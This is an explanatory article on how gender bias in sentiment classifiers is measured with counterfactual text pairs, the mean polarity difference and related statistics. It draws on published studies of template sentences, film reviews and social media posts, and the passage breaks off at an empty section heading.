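# Gender bias in sentiment classifiers: the mean polarity difference and how training data affects it

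## What is gender bias in a sentiment classifier?

A sentiment classifier is a program that sorts texts by whether they express a positive or a negative attitude. Companies and researchers use these programs on reviews, posts and messages that are too numerous for people to read. Classifiers learn from human writing, and many of them give slightly different scores to two texts that differ only in whether they mention a man or a woman. Researchers call this gender bias, though they also use the term for other faults. The mean polarity difference measures this bias as the male version's score minus the female version's score, averaged over many such pairs of texts.

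### Scores and their uses

In their textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (2025), Jurafsky and Martin describe sentiment as the favourable or unfavourable stance a writer takes toward something, such as a film, a restaurant or a political candidate. A sentiment classifier assigns a text one class from a fixed set, often just "positive" and "negative", sometimes with "neutral" as well. Many classifiers also compute a probability for each class. A text's polarity score is the classifier's output for it, usually the predicted probability that the text is positive. This probability ranges from 0 to 1, and with two classes the label changes at 0.5.

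A probability of this kind measures the classifier's confidence, not how strong the feeling is. A lukewarm but clear recommendation can score 0.99. Other systems predict strength directly. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) tested 219 entries to a research competition to rate the intensity of an emotion, or of positive feeling in general, in a tweet. Those ratings also ran from 0 to 1, but a gap of 0.03 between two of them doesn't mean the same thing as a gap of 0.03 between two probabilities. Commercial products often use coarser scales. Zendesk's customer service software, for example, sorts requests under five labels from "Very Positive" to "Very Negative".

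Reviews are the classic training material, because each one comes with a star rating that can serve as its label. Social media researchers commonly measure the share of posts that express some emotion and compare it with a baseline. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, cite earlier work that found a 40% rise in sadness in the United States after the death of the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and an 80% rise in anger in Germany after the Hanau shootings. In customer service, the score can affect who gets help first. Zendesk's *Intelligent triage use cases and workflows* includes prioritising negative requests among its uses, and Microsoft describes a rule that gives requests with low predicted sentiment a higher priority for agents with the right training.

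### Three ways to build a classifier

The oldest method in common use counts words and feeds the counts to a linear model. The model learns a weight for each count, or other simple feature of the text, from labelled examples. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum z to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Jurafsky and Martin work through a short film review with made-up weights. The review has three words from a list of positive words (weight 2.5), two from a list of negative words (−5.0), one "no" (−1.2), three first- or second-person pronouns (0.5) and no exclamation mark. The logarithm of its length is 4.19 (weight 0.7), and the constant is 0.1. The sum is 0.833, and σ(0.833) is 0.70, so the classifier labels the review positive.

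Gender could affect such a sum through the weights of gendered words. Suppose the model also had a weight of 0.2 for "actress" and 0 for "actor", because the reviews it was trained on were slightly more positive when they mentioned actresses. A review that scores 0.70 with "actor" in it would then score 0.74 with "actress", although the opinion is the same. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found small differences of this sort in their baseline model, which used only the single words in its labelled tweets and tended to rate sentences about women as more positive.

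Word counts ignore order and context, whereas a pre-trained encoder, a type of neural network, represents each word using the words around it. The best-known example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. In pre-training, developers hide some of the words in a large body of text and adjust the network's parameters (its internal numbers) until it predicts the missing words well. This requires no labelling, because the text itself contains the answers. BERT was pre-trained on English Wikipedia and a large collection of books. In fine-tuning, which comes next, a developer adds a small output layer for the task and continues training on labelled examples, adjusting the parameters so that the predicted class matches the label. Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, fine-tuned seven such models, with between 11 million and 355 million parameters, on the 25,000 training reviews of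 a public dataset from the film site IMDB. Reviews with four stars or fewer out of ten counted as negative and those with seven or more as positive. The labelled part of the dataset excludes reviews with five or six stars.

An association between gender and praise can therefore enter at either stage. Pre-training a model is expensive, so most developers download one of a small number of public models instead. Jentzsch and Turan point out that many do so without examining it. Whatever the model has learned about men and women may carry over to every classifier built on it.

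A large language model can classify sentiment without further training. The user writes an instruction, called a prompt, and the model answers. Smirnov and colleagues gave nine such models a prompt that asked for a sentiment label ("negative", "neutral" or "positive") in a fixed format, followed by the post. Researchers call this zero-shot use when the prompt contains no worked examples. The model answers with a word, so the user has to extract a polarity score separately, for instance by asking for a number. *Use Customer sentiment analysis to route and prioritize support in Helpdesk*, from the marketing software company Klaviyo, describes a language model that scores every new customer conversation from 0 to 10.

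How the three compare depends on the task. *NEPSEE* (2026), a benchmark for Nepali, reports macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts each class equally and has a maximum of 1. With three classes, the best word-count model scored 0.766 and the best fine-tuned encoder 0.877, and large language models did about as well as the encoders. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that most of the large language models matched or beat a fine-tuned encoder on sentiment. Large language models have more difficulty with finer emotional categories. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reviews several comparisons in which smaller fine-tuned models stayed ahead, but treats the question as open. Fine-tuned encoders are also much cheaper to run over millions of posts, which is probably why they remain in use.

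### Three things called gender bias

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology, 15 of them on sentiment analysis, and found that even papers about the same task often used the word "bias" in different senses. Some were about how a system treats the people a text mentions, and others about how it treats the people who write. For sentiment classifiers, it helps to separate these two kinds of bias from each other and from stereotypes about particular emotions.

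The sentence "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking", from Kiritchenko and Mohammad, and the same sentence with "my dad" form a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of a text that differ only in the gender of the people mentioned. The swap doesn't change how heartbreaking the conversation was, so in their view a classifier should give both versions the same score. Nobody needs to know the right score for either sentence, because the test only checks whether the two scores are equal. Jentzsch and Turan apply the same idea to real film reviews, replacing every gendered word on a list so that a review of a mixed cast becomes one all-male and one all-female text.

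The difference can favor either men or women. *Bias Beyond English* (2023) contrasts sentiment analysis with the classification of biographies, where stereotypes link men with prestigious jobs and the bias is generally against women. In sentiment analysis, stereotypes link men with competence but also with violence and aggression, and a few studies have found that classifiers sometimes score texts about women as more positive. A sensible measure therefore has to keep the sign of the difference, as the mean polarity difference does. It addresses only one of the three kinds of bias, the kind tied to the person mentioned.

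A classifier can also be more accurate on texts written by one gender than on texts written by the other. Thelwall (2018), in *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis*, warned users that performance varies with the author's gender, and Smirnov and colleagues found higher error rates for posts by men. Counterfactual pairs, which differ only in their gendered words, cannot detect this. The post "can't face another week of this" contains no gendered words, so the swap leaves it unchanged and the polarity difference is exactly zero, however often the classifier misclassifies such posts by men. Kiritchenko and Mohammad state that their study does not examine accuracy by author.

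A classifier can also be biased by linking particular emotions to a gender according to stereotype, such as anger to men and sadness to women. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) told five language models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, to answer as a man or as a woman and name the main emotion they would feel in each of 7,586 situations. Real people had described these situations, which included a serious argument with someone dear. Over all models and wordings, the answer was "anger" 13,173 times for men and 7,042 times for women, and "sadness" 6,886 times for men and 10,635 times for women. For the related task of recognising emotions from image captions, *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model as unbiased if it assigns each emotion equally often to men and to women.

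A polarity score can miss such a stereotype entirely, because anger and sadness are both negative. If a classifier labelled a man's complaint as anger and the same complaint from a woman as sadness, both might well score 0.05. The limitation comes from the polarity output, since counterfactual pairs also work with systems that rate individual emotions. Kiritchenko and Mohammad used them that way too. For fear, 23 of 46 systems gave consistently higher ratings to the male versions and 12 to the female ones. For joy the pattern reversed, with 8 of 45 systems rating the male versions higher and 25 the female ones.

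### What harm could it do?

Jentzsch and Turan are concerned with how bias could affect films. A recommendation service might estimate how much viewers liked a film by running a classifier over their reviews. Reviews of a film with a mostly female cast will use words like "she" and "actress" often. If those words lower the score, the film ranks below an equally popular one with a male cast, and fewer people see it. Jentzsch and Turan say this could cause financial and social harm and reinforce an existing imbalance in the film industry. However, they measured classifier scores and did not test a recommendation service, so the lost audience is plausible but was not observed.

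Allocational harm arises when an automated system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between social groups. Loans and jobs are the standard examples, but money and audiences also count. Representational harm arises when a system shows a group in a worse light than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. Blodgett and colleagues use this distinction in their survey and argue that representational harm matters in its own right. Of the 146 papers they surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

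*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) concludes that image and language systems are less prone to allocational harm because they seldom allocate anything. Customer service is an exception, because the classifier helps to allocate the limited attention of trained staff. Kiritchenko and Mohammad imagine a support system that puts an angry man's call ahead of an equally angry woman's. Under the priority rule that Microsoft describes, a seemingly flattering bias would also do harm, because a classifier that scored messages about women as more positive would leave "my wife's order never arrived" waiting longer than "my husband's order never arrived". The effect would depend on the messages containing gendered words, and many complaints contain none.

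Representational harm is harder to identify in a classifier, since its scores usually stay inside a larger system and no reader sees them. Jurafsky and Martin nevertheless use sentiment scores as their example of it. Most of the systems in the 2018 competition gave lower sentiment scores to sentences with African American first names, which Jurafsky and Martin think reflects and perpetuates a stereotype. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) distinguishes what a system does from the effect this has on people. In those terms, a difference in scores is something the system does, and whether it harms anyone depends on how the scores are used.

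The other kinds of bias match other kinds of harm better. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "quality-of-service harm" for systems that work less well for some groups of users, which covers unequal accuracy between male and female authors. The 2022 survey *Towards an Enhanced Understanding of Bias in Pre-trained Neural Language Models* uses "affective harm" for systems that tie a group to a particular emotion, as in the stereotype of the angry black woman.

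Gender bias in a classifier can also distort research. Suppose a political scientist runs a classifier over thousands of news articles to find out whether the press treats female candidates more harshly than male ones. If the classifier scores identical sentences 0.02 lower when they are about a woman, part of the measured harshness comes from the classifier, and the researcher cannot tell how much from the articles alone.

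## How is the mean polarity difference calculated?

To compute a mean polarity difference, a tester needs a trained classifier, a set of texts and a list of word pairs. The arithmetic is easy, and the tester needs judgement mostly for choosing the texts and word pairs.

### Making the two versions

The texts can be invented or real. Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote eleven templates. Seven had a slot for an emotion word, filled with 20 different words each, and four had no such slot, which makes 144 sentence frames. Each frame gave eleven comparisons, or 1,584 in all. Ten of the comparisons for each frame used a pair of phrases, such as "my son" and "my daughter". The eleventh compared the average score over all the male first names with the average over all the female ones, because first names have no natural partner of the other gender. Jentzsch and Turan used real texts, the 25,000 labelled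 IMDB reviews that they had kept out of training.

The next step is to choose the pairs of gendered terms. Jentzsch and Turan tried three sets: five pairs of pronouns, 17 pairs made up largely of family words, and 341 pairs covering every clearly gendered word they could collect. The words in a pair should differ only in gender. *Bias Beyond English* gives the example of "boy", which should become "girl". Swapping it for "woman" would also change the person's age, "lady" would change the register, and "sister" would add a family relationship.

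A program then replaces every listed word. Anand (2023), in *Studying the impacts of pre-training using ChatGPT generated text on downstream tasks*, prints both versions of a review of a silent film from 1917. The original describes "a young girl who becomes clan chieftain after her father dies". In the male version, "young girl" becomes "young bloke", and in the female version, "father" becomes "mother". The replacements also introduce errors. "Her" can correspond to either "his" or "him", and the program turned "i couldn't spot her" into "i couldn't spot his". In the female version, a brother named Owen Moore became "her sister owen moore". If an error like this changes the score, the change counts as gender bias. *BTC-SAM* (2025) instead uses a large language model to write test sentences for sentiment classifiers and then rewrite each one for the other gender. This should produce fewer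 grammatical errors, though the model may change something besides gender.

### The two averages

Let mᵢ be the polarity score of the male version of text i, fᵢ the score of its female version, and N the number of pairs. Then:

mean polarity difference = (1/N) × Σ (mᵢ − fᵢ)

mean absolute difference = (1/N) × Σ |mᵢ − fᵢ|

If scores run from 0 to 1, the mean polarity difference can range from −1 to 1 and the mean absolute difference from 0 to 1. A positive mean polarity difference means that the classifier rates male versions more positively on average, and a negative one means the reverse. The order of subtraction is a convention. Jentzsch and Turan, like Anand, subtract the female score from the male score. Kiritchenko and Mohammad use the opposite order, so comparing their results with the others requires reversing the sign.

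Four invented reviews show how the two averages behave:

| Review | Male version | Female version | Difference | Absolute difference | Label flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 | 0.02 | no |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.53 | −0.05 | 0.05 | yes |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.66 | +0.05 | 0.05 | no |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.10 | +0.02 | 0.02 | no |
| Average | | | +0.01 | 0.035 | 1 in 4 |

The differences for reviews 2 and 3 cancel, leaving a total of 0.04 across four reviews. The mean polarity difference is therefore +0.01, although the average absolute difference is 0.035 and one review changed from negative to positive. Much larger differences can also cancel. A classifier that scored male versions 0.3 higher in half of all reviews and 0.3 lower in the other half would have a mean polarity difference of zero.

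The mean absolute difference would reveal such a classifier, but not the direction of its bias. A value of 0.035 could come from a classifier that favours men, women or neither on average, so Jentzsch and Turan report both measures. The mean polarity difference is never larger in size than the mean absolute difference, and the two are equal in size only if no two pairs differ in opposite directions. A large gap between their sizes suggests that which gender the classifier favours depends on the text.

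Kiritchenko and Mohammad handle cancellation differently, by reporting two averages for each system, one over the pairs in which the female version scored higher and one over the pairs in which it scored lower. Neither average is a mean polarity difference, and the mean polarity difference cannot be calculated from them without the number of pairs in each group.

Both averages also depend on which reviews N counts. A review that contains no word from the term set has two identical versions and a difference of zero, so including it pulls both averages towards zero. In Jentzsch and Turan's pronoun test, about 8,700 of the 25,000 reviews had a difference of zero. Their main results leave these reviews out, although their formula averages over all reviews; the appendix gives both figures. For one model, the mean absolute difference was 0.0021 without the zero-difference reviews and 0.0014 with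 them. The larger figure describes the effect on reviews that the swap can change, while the smaller one describes the effect on the whole collection.

### Five classes instead of a probability

Some classifiers predict a star rating. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, use five classes, from 1 for very negative to 5 for very positive, and treat the class number as the score. The formula stays the same, but the result can range from −4 to 4. Dividing it by four makes it comparable with a result on the 0-to-1 scale.

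In their graphs, they shade a band around zero equal to 3% of the output range, which is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 0.12 on a scale from 1 to 5. On the 1 to 5 scale, a mean of 0.12 could arise if the female version scored one class lower in 12 of every 100 pairs, or if it fell from the highest class to the lowest in 3 of every 100. The 3% figure comes from Kiritchenko and Mohammad, who found average differences of at most that size. However, they used the one-sided averages described above. An average over all pairs would be smaller because the two sides partly cancel, so the band is more lenient than it looks. *Bias Beyond English*, which also uses the band, calls it an arbitrary choice and warns that values inside it may still be unacceptable.

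Class numbers hide small shifts, since a score has to cross a boundary before anything changes. On the other hand, they make it easy to see what kind of changes an average consists of. The tester counts how often each male label occurs together with each female label and puts the counts in a table. This one shows 100 invented pairs:

| Male version ↓ / Female version → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
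| **1** | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 3 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 17 |

Pairs with equal labels lie on the diagonal. Below it the male version has the higher label, and above it the female version does. Here twelve pairs lie one step below the diagonal, so the mean is 0.12. A second classifier might have 97 pairs on the diagonal and three in the bottom left corner, where the male version gets a 5 and the female version a 1. Its mean and mean absolute difference are also 0.12, so neither average distinguishes the two classifiers. The share of label flips is misleading because it is lower for the second classifier (3% against 12%), even though each flip is larger. The variance of the differences distinguishes them (0.11 for the first and 0.47 for the second), but only the table shows where the changes occur.

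Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found this problem in two Chinese classifiers whose averages were similar in size but opposite in sign. One mostly moved labels by a single class, while the other often moved them from one extreme to the other. They consider the jumps between extremes more worrying and advise against relying on averages alone. Their tables omit the correct label, so readers cannot tell which of the two versions the classifier got wrong.

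### Why not compare real texts about men and women?

A simpler method, comparing the average scores of reviews that mention mostly men and reviews that mention mostly women, would not separate the classifier's bias from real differences between the reviews. If reviewers preferred the films with female casts, a perfectly fair classifier could give average scores of 0.58 for the reviews about men and 0.63 for the reviews about women, a difference of −0.05. The comparison could also hide a real bias. If the classifier took 0.05 off every review about women, and those reviews deserved scores 0.05 higher, the two averages would be equal.

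The two reviews in a counterfactual pair discuss the same film, express the same opinion and use nearly the same wording, so any difference in score must come from the swapped words. For this reason, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, uses pairs as its main evidence and comparisons between groups of patients as secondary evidence.

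Using pairs also removes a lot of statistical noise. Scores vary widely from review to review. If their standard deviation is 0.4, the difference between the averages of two separate groups of 1,000 reviews has a standard error of about 0.018, which is too large to reliably detect a bias of 0.01. Differences within pairs vary far less. If their standard deviation is 0.05, the standard error for 1,000 pairs is about 0.0016.

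*Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) calls the two approaches group fairness and counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) points out that a classifier can pass one test and fail the other. If the available texts mention men only in war films and women only in comedies, a classifier could be right about all of them, and so equally accurate for both groups, but still fail on a war film with women in it. Comparing the pairs would reveal this fault. Another classifier might give both versions of every text the same score but be accurate only on the war films.

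The method assumes that swapping the gendered words in a sentence leaves the correct answer unchanged. Garg and colleagues studied toxic comments, where similar swaps sometimes break this assumption. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a good classifier should score them differently. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and expect them in sentiment analysis as well. An average that includes these pairs counts some correct behaviour as bias.

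### What the significance tests ask

Even if a classifier had no systematic preference, the differences over a limited set of texts would rarely average exactly zero. A paired t-test measures how surprising the observed mean would be if the true mean difference were zero. It divides the mean by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √N. For the four reviews above, the standard deviation is 0.042 and the standard error is 0.021, so t is 0.47. The p-value is about 0.67, which means that if the true mean difference were zero, a mean at least this far from zero would occur about two times in three.

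The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether the differences are spread symmetrically around zero, using ranks instead of the raw differences. It sets aside pairs with no difference, ranks the rest by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. In the example, the positive ranks add up to 6.5 and the negative ones to 3.5, where an even split would be 5 and 5. Jentzsch and Turan chose this test because they could not assume that their scores followed a normal distribution, which the t-test strictly requires in small samples.

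The two tests can indicate bias in opposite directions. If nine male versions score 0.01 higher than their partners and a tenth scores 0.20 lower, the mean difference is −0.011, which favours women, but the positive ranks add up to 45 and the single negative rank is 10. A significant Wilcoxon result therefore doesn't guarantee that the mean polarity difference has the expected sign.

Neither test measures how large a bias is, as Czarnowska and colleagues stress. With 25,000 pairs and the same standard deviation of 0.042, a mean difference of 0.0006 would be significant at the usual 5% level. A confidence interval is more informative because it gives a range of plausible sizes. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which applies the same kind of paired comparison to job applicants' scores, reports one alongside the Wilcoxon test. It computes the interval by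 bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed differences and recording how much the mean varies.

Testing many classifiers requires a stricter significance threshold. Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran 438 tests, and about 22 would have been significant at the 5% level by chance even if no system had been biased. They applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a result needed a p-value below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001. Both tests also assume that the pairs are independent. This assumption is doubtful for 1,584 pairs built from eleven templates, and the p-values are probably too small as a result.

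Anand also uses a paired t-test, but to compare the bias of two models. A non-significant result there means that he found no clear difference in bias between the models, but each could still favour one gender.

### Related measures

The share of label flips counts the pairs whose two versions receive different classes:

share of label flips = (number of pairs with different predicted classes) / N

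*iFlip* (2026) uses the same formula to check whether an edit meant to change a classifier's decision has done so. Flips matter because many applications use only the label. But *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) notes that flips depend on the threshold as well as the scores. In the worked example, review 2 flips at a threshold of 0.5. No review would flip at 0.6, and only review 3 would at 0.7. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend using at least one measure based on labels and one based on probabilities, since a probability can shift without changing the label.

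The share of flips has no direction either. *EQUITRIAGE* adds one by dividing the number of flips that disadvantage the female patient by the number that disadvantage the male patient. If a system's answers are partly random, the label may change even when the same text is entered twice. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of clinical language-model agents, measures this ordinary disagreement first and then compares the flips with it. The comparison can miss real effects, since a shift of 0.1 in the probability of an answer adds only 0.01 to the expected share of flips.

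Garg and colleagues proposed the counterfactual token fairness gap for cases with more than two groups. For a text x with score s(x), it averages over all the versions x′ that a swap can produce:

gap(x) = average over x′ of |s(x) − s(x′)|

The gap for a whole dataset is the average gap over all texts that contain at least one word to swap. With two genders and one swapped version per text, it equals the mean absolute difference over those texts, which is 0.035 in the example. The gap has no sign, so it doesn't show which gender a classifier favours.

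Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, compare whole distributions of scores, because they study language models that can continue the same prompt in many ways. Their measure is the Wasserstein-1 distance. For scores between 0 and 1 it is:

distance = average over all thresholds t from 0 to 1 of |share of male versions above t − share of female versions above t|

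The distance between the distributions of the four male and four female scores in the example is also 0.035. It can be smaller than the mean absolute difference because it ignores which scores belong together. If one review scored 0.6 as male and 0.4 as female, and another scored 0.4 as male and 0.6 as female, the two distributions would be identical and the distance would be zero, but the mean absolute difference would be 0.2. Huang and colleagues therefore also compute the distance separately for each template and average the results, which prevents differences between templates from cancelling out.

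Without the absolute value signs, the formula's average over all thresholds is exactly the mean polarity difference. A value of +0.01 therefore means that, averaged over every possible threshold, the share of male versions labelled positive is one percentage point higher than the share of female versions. At the threshold in use, the gap may be larger or have the opposite sign. In the example, at a threshold of 0.5, two of the four male versions and three of the female versions count as positive.

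## How large are the measured differences, and when do they matter?

Researchers mostly report mean polarity differences smaller than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the scores for two versions of a single sentence can differ by more than ten times as much. A mean difference of that size can be harmless or serious, depending on how the user turns scores into decisions.

### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

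The broadest evidence comes from the 219 competition systems that Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested in 2018. Their test set, the Equity Evaluation Corpus, contains 8,640 short English sentences built from eleven templates. Each template has a slot for a person, with 60 possible fillers: ten pairs of phrases, such as "my uncle" and "my aunt", and 40 first names, half male and half female. Seven templates also include an emotion word, and these words cover anger, fear, joy and sadness equally. These templates produce 8,400 of the sentences, such as "My daughter feels devastated". The other four have no emotion word and produce the remaining 240, such as "I saw my aunt in the market".

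Fifty teams had entered the systems in SemEval-2018, a research competition. Each system rated either the intensity of one emotion or valence, which is how positive the writer's state of mind is. The organisers supplied labelled tweets for training and allowed any other resources. They also asked every team to run its system on a second set of sentences. They explained only after the competition that this set tested for bias, so no team could have adjusted its system to do well on it.

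Each system produced 1,584 differences between male and female versions, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad applied a paired t-test with the Bonferroni correction. About three quarters of the systems on each emotion task had a significant difference, as did 31 of the 36 valence systems:

| Task | Systems | Female versions higher | Male versions higher | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
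| Valence | 36 | 22 | 9 | 5 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 11 |

The differences were small. They are given here as male score minus female score, which reverses the published signs. The 22 valence systems that favoured women had an average difference of −0.023 over the pairs in which the female version scored higher and +0.013 over the pairs in which the male version did, so their mean polarity differences must average between −0.023 and 0. For the nine systems that favoured men, the two figures were −0.012 and +0.014, so the average must be between 0 and +0.014.

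Individual pairs could differ far more, with changes to one word or phrase producing differences of up to 0.34 in the study. For some valence systems, the distance between the pair most favourable to men and the pair most favourable to women was as much as 0.57. This range tended to be narrower for the ten or fifteen most accurate systems on each task, and for some of the least accurate. Systems of middling accuracy were the most sensitive to gendered words.

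Kiritchenko and Mohammad's word-count baseline learned only from the labelled tweets, so its bias could not have come from pre-training. It rated female versions as more positive and tended to rate male versions as angrier, more fearful and sadder. The range of its differences was between 0.09 and 0.2, depending on the task. Some gendered words must have appeared more often in tweets with particular labels. The organisers found these tweets by searching Twitter for emotion words and considered only the emotion when labelling them. This procedure is fairly standard, so other datasets may well contain similar patterns. Kiritchenko and Mohammad add that a different learning method or extra resources can strengthen, reverse or mask a bias in the labelled data.

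### Consistency and size

Systems without a significant difference did not necessarily score the two genders more equally. On the four emotion tasks, they had the largest differences within pairs. These differences averaged between 0.040 and 0.049 in size, both for the pairs with a higher male score and for the pairs with a higher female score. For the systems with a significant difference, the corresponding averages were between 0.008 and 0.025. On valence, the two groups were about equal.

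This happens because the t-test measures how consistently the differences go in one direction. If a system's differences cancel out, t is zero however large they are. By contrast, a system that scores male versions 0.005 lower on average over the 1,584 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.01, has a t of about −20. That is very strong evidence of a bias, although the differences are small. Most of the systems with no significant difference also did badly on the ordinary tweets, so their result is more likely due to erratic scoring than to fairness. Among the accurate systems, the proportion with a significant gender difference was even higher than in the table.

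Whether a difference is significant also depends on the number of pairs. Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeated their analysis using only the sentences without emotion words, which left 44 pairs. The number of valence systems with a significant difference fell from 31 to 5, all of which favoured women. Yet the average differences across all 36 systems grew slightly in size, from −0.020 to −0.025 in pairs with a higher female score and from +0.014 to +0.017 in pairs with a higher male score. With 36 times fewer pairs, the standard error is six times larger if the differences vary as much as before. The smallest mean difference the corrected test can detect rises from about a tenth of a standard deviation with 1,584 pairs to nearly two thirds of one with 44. Kiritchenko and Mohammad conclude that gendered words can have more influence on neutral sentences, which is plausible because a sentence such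 as "I talked to my sister yesterday" contains little else that could affect a classifier's score.

Their results for race also show that a difference can be consistent without being large. On valence, 33 of the 36 systems scored sentences with African American and European American names significantly differently, more than for gender. But the range of differences was at most 0.15, compared with 0.57 for gender. Each race comparison averaged over twenty names on either side, which probably removed much of the variation between individual words and made a small, steady difference easier to detect.

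### Social media posts and headlines

Template sentences are short and artificial, and real text may give different results. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Bias in Social Media Sentiment Analysis* (Yeganegi, Hassani and Komendantova, 2025) tested five common tools on posts about the 2023 earthquake in Morocco. Two of the tools, Microsoft Azure and a version of the pre-trained encoder RoBERTa, learned from data. The other three, SentimentR, TextBlob and VADER, rely mainly on word lists. The 10,053 posts came from about two and a half hours on the morning after the earthquake, and only 137 contained a gender-specific word. The study used the language model GPT-3.5-turbo to find these words and produce two new versions of each post, one with every gendered word switched to the other gender and one with neutral words, such as "spouse" for "wife".

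Yeganegi and colleagues measured bias by the distance of both gendered versions from the neutral one:

index = |original − neutral| + |switched − neutral|

For tools that output probabilities for negative, neutral and positive, the index adds up how far the original and gender-switched versions of a text are from the gender-neutral version, across all three classes. The index has no sign, so it doesn't show which gender a tool favours, but it does limit how large the mean absolute difference can be. The original and switched versions can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from the gender-neutral version, and because the three probabilities always add up to 1, a single one can account for at most half of the total change. Azure's average index was 0.184, so switching the gender changed the probability of "positive" by at most 0.092 on average. RoBERTa's average of 0.072 gives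 a limit of 0.036. The real differences may be much smaller.

SentimentR and TextBlob output a single score instead of probabilities, so their averages of 0.040 and 0.010 are not comparable with the others. VADER's index was almost zero, but VADER had labelled every post neutral, including those about people caught in the disaster. Yeganegi and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives all texts the same score passes any test of this kind. A low value is therefore reassuring only if the classifier is also accurate.

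They judged the bias of all five tools on these posts to be low. Its effect on a measure of public mood is even smaller, because 98.6% of the posts contained no gendered words. Even at the upper limit for Azure, switching the gender in all 137 posts would change the average probability of "positive" over the whole collection by only about 0.001.

Choczyńska (2026), in an article published by Statistics Poland, compared gender with other sources of bias. She used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to score Polish headlines about the economy, varying the country, political party or gender mentioned. Scores for otherwise identical headlines differed consistently from country to country. References to gender or party also changed some scores, but had considerably weaker effects. To address the country effect, Choczyńska proposed having the model mask the names of countries and nationalities before scoring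 a headline.

### From scores to decisions

Suppose a tester has 25,000 pairs of film reviews, with a mean polarity difference of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The standard error is 0.02/√25,000, or about 0.00013, and t is about 16, so chance is not a credible explanation. But if a company uses the classifier only to label reviews as positive or negative, a difference within a pair changes a label only if the threshold lies between the pair's two scores.

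How often that happens depends on how many reviews score close to the threshold. Suppose 2% of the 25,000 reviews, or 500, score between 0.45 and 0.55, which is 50 for every step of 0.01. If the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, the two versions of a review are about 0.016 apart on average, and about 80 reviews would have one version on each side of 0.5. The male version would be the positive one in about 45 of these and the female version in about 35, so the male versions would get about ten more positive labels in total. If 40% of the reviews scored between 0.45 and 0.55, the same differences would give the two versions different labels in about 1,600 reviews, and the male versions would get about 200 more positive labels.

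Besides the posts, Yeganegi and colleagues tested 18 pairs of invented sentences, such as "My aunt is in an earthquake" and "My uncle is in an earthquake". In the probabilities they published, switching the gender changed the probability of "negative" by an average of 0.06, ignoring the sign, for both Azure and RoBERTa. Azure still labelled all 36 sentences negative, because its probabilities for that class were never below 0.59. RoBERTa often rated "negative" and "neutral" as almost equally likely, and it gave the two sentences different labels in seven of the 18 pairs. In five of those seven, only the female version was labelled negative.

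Changing the threshold can also change the result. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) notes that equal rates of positive decisions for two groups at one threshold do not guarantee equal rates at another. If a support team tests for bias at a threshold of 0.5 and later lowers it to 0.2 to prioritise only the angriest messages, the test no longer describes the team's decisions. Because the mean polarity difference averages over all thresholds, it can understate the gaps at individual ones. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) proves that the difference between two groups' average scores is a lower bound on the average size of the gap over all thresholds. A company with a fixed threshold can count how many male and female versions score above it.

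Small differences can matter more in rankings, which have no fixed threshold. If 100 films had average review scores spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.80, neighbouring films would be about 0.001 apart. A classifier that took 0.002 off the average score of a film with a female cast would then move it down about two places. If neighbouring films were 0.02 apart, the same reduction would not change the order. Jentzsch and Turan found a mean absolute difference of about 0.002 for one of their models, although differences in opposite directions would partly cancel in a film's average.

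In research that compares averages, such as the imagined study of how the press treats female candidates, the importance of a bias depends on its size relative to the effect. A bias of 0.02 is unimportant if the articles really differ by 0.3, but it would account for most of a measured gap of 0.03. For reasons like this, *Bias Beyond English* argues that what counts as "no bias" differs between applications, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad leave open whether the differences of up to 3% they found would have serious consequences.

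### Scores near 0 and 1

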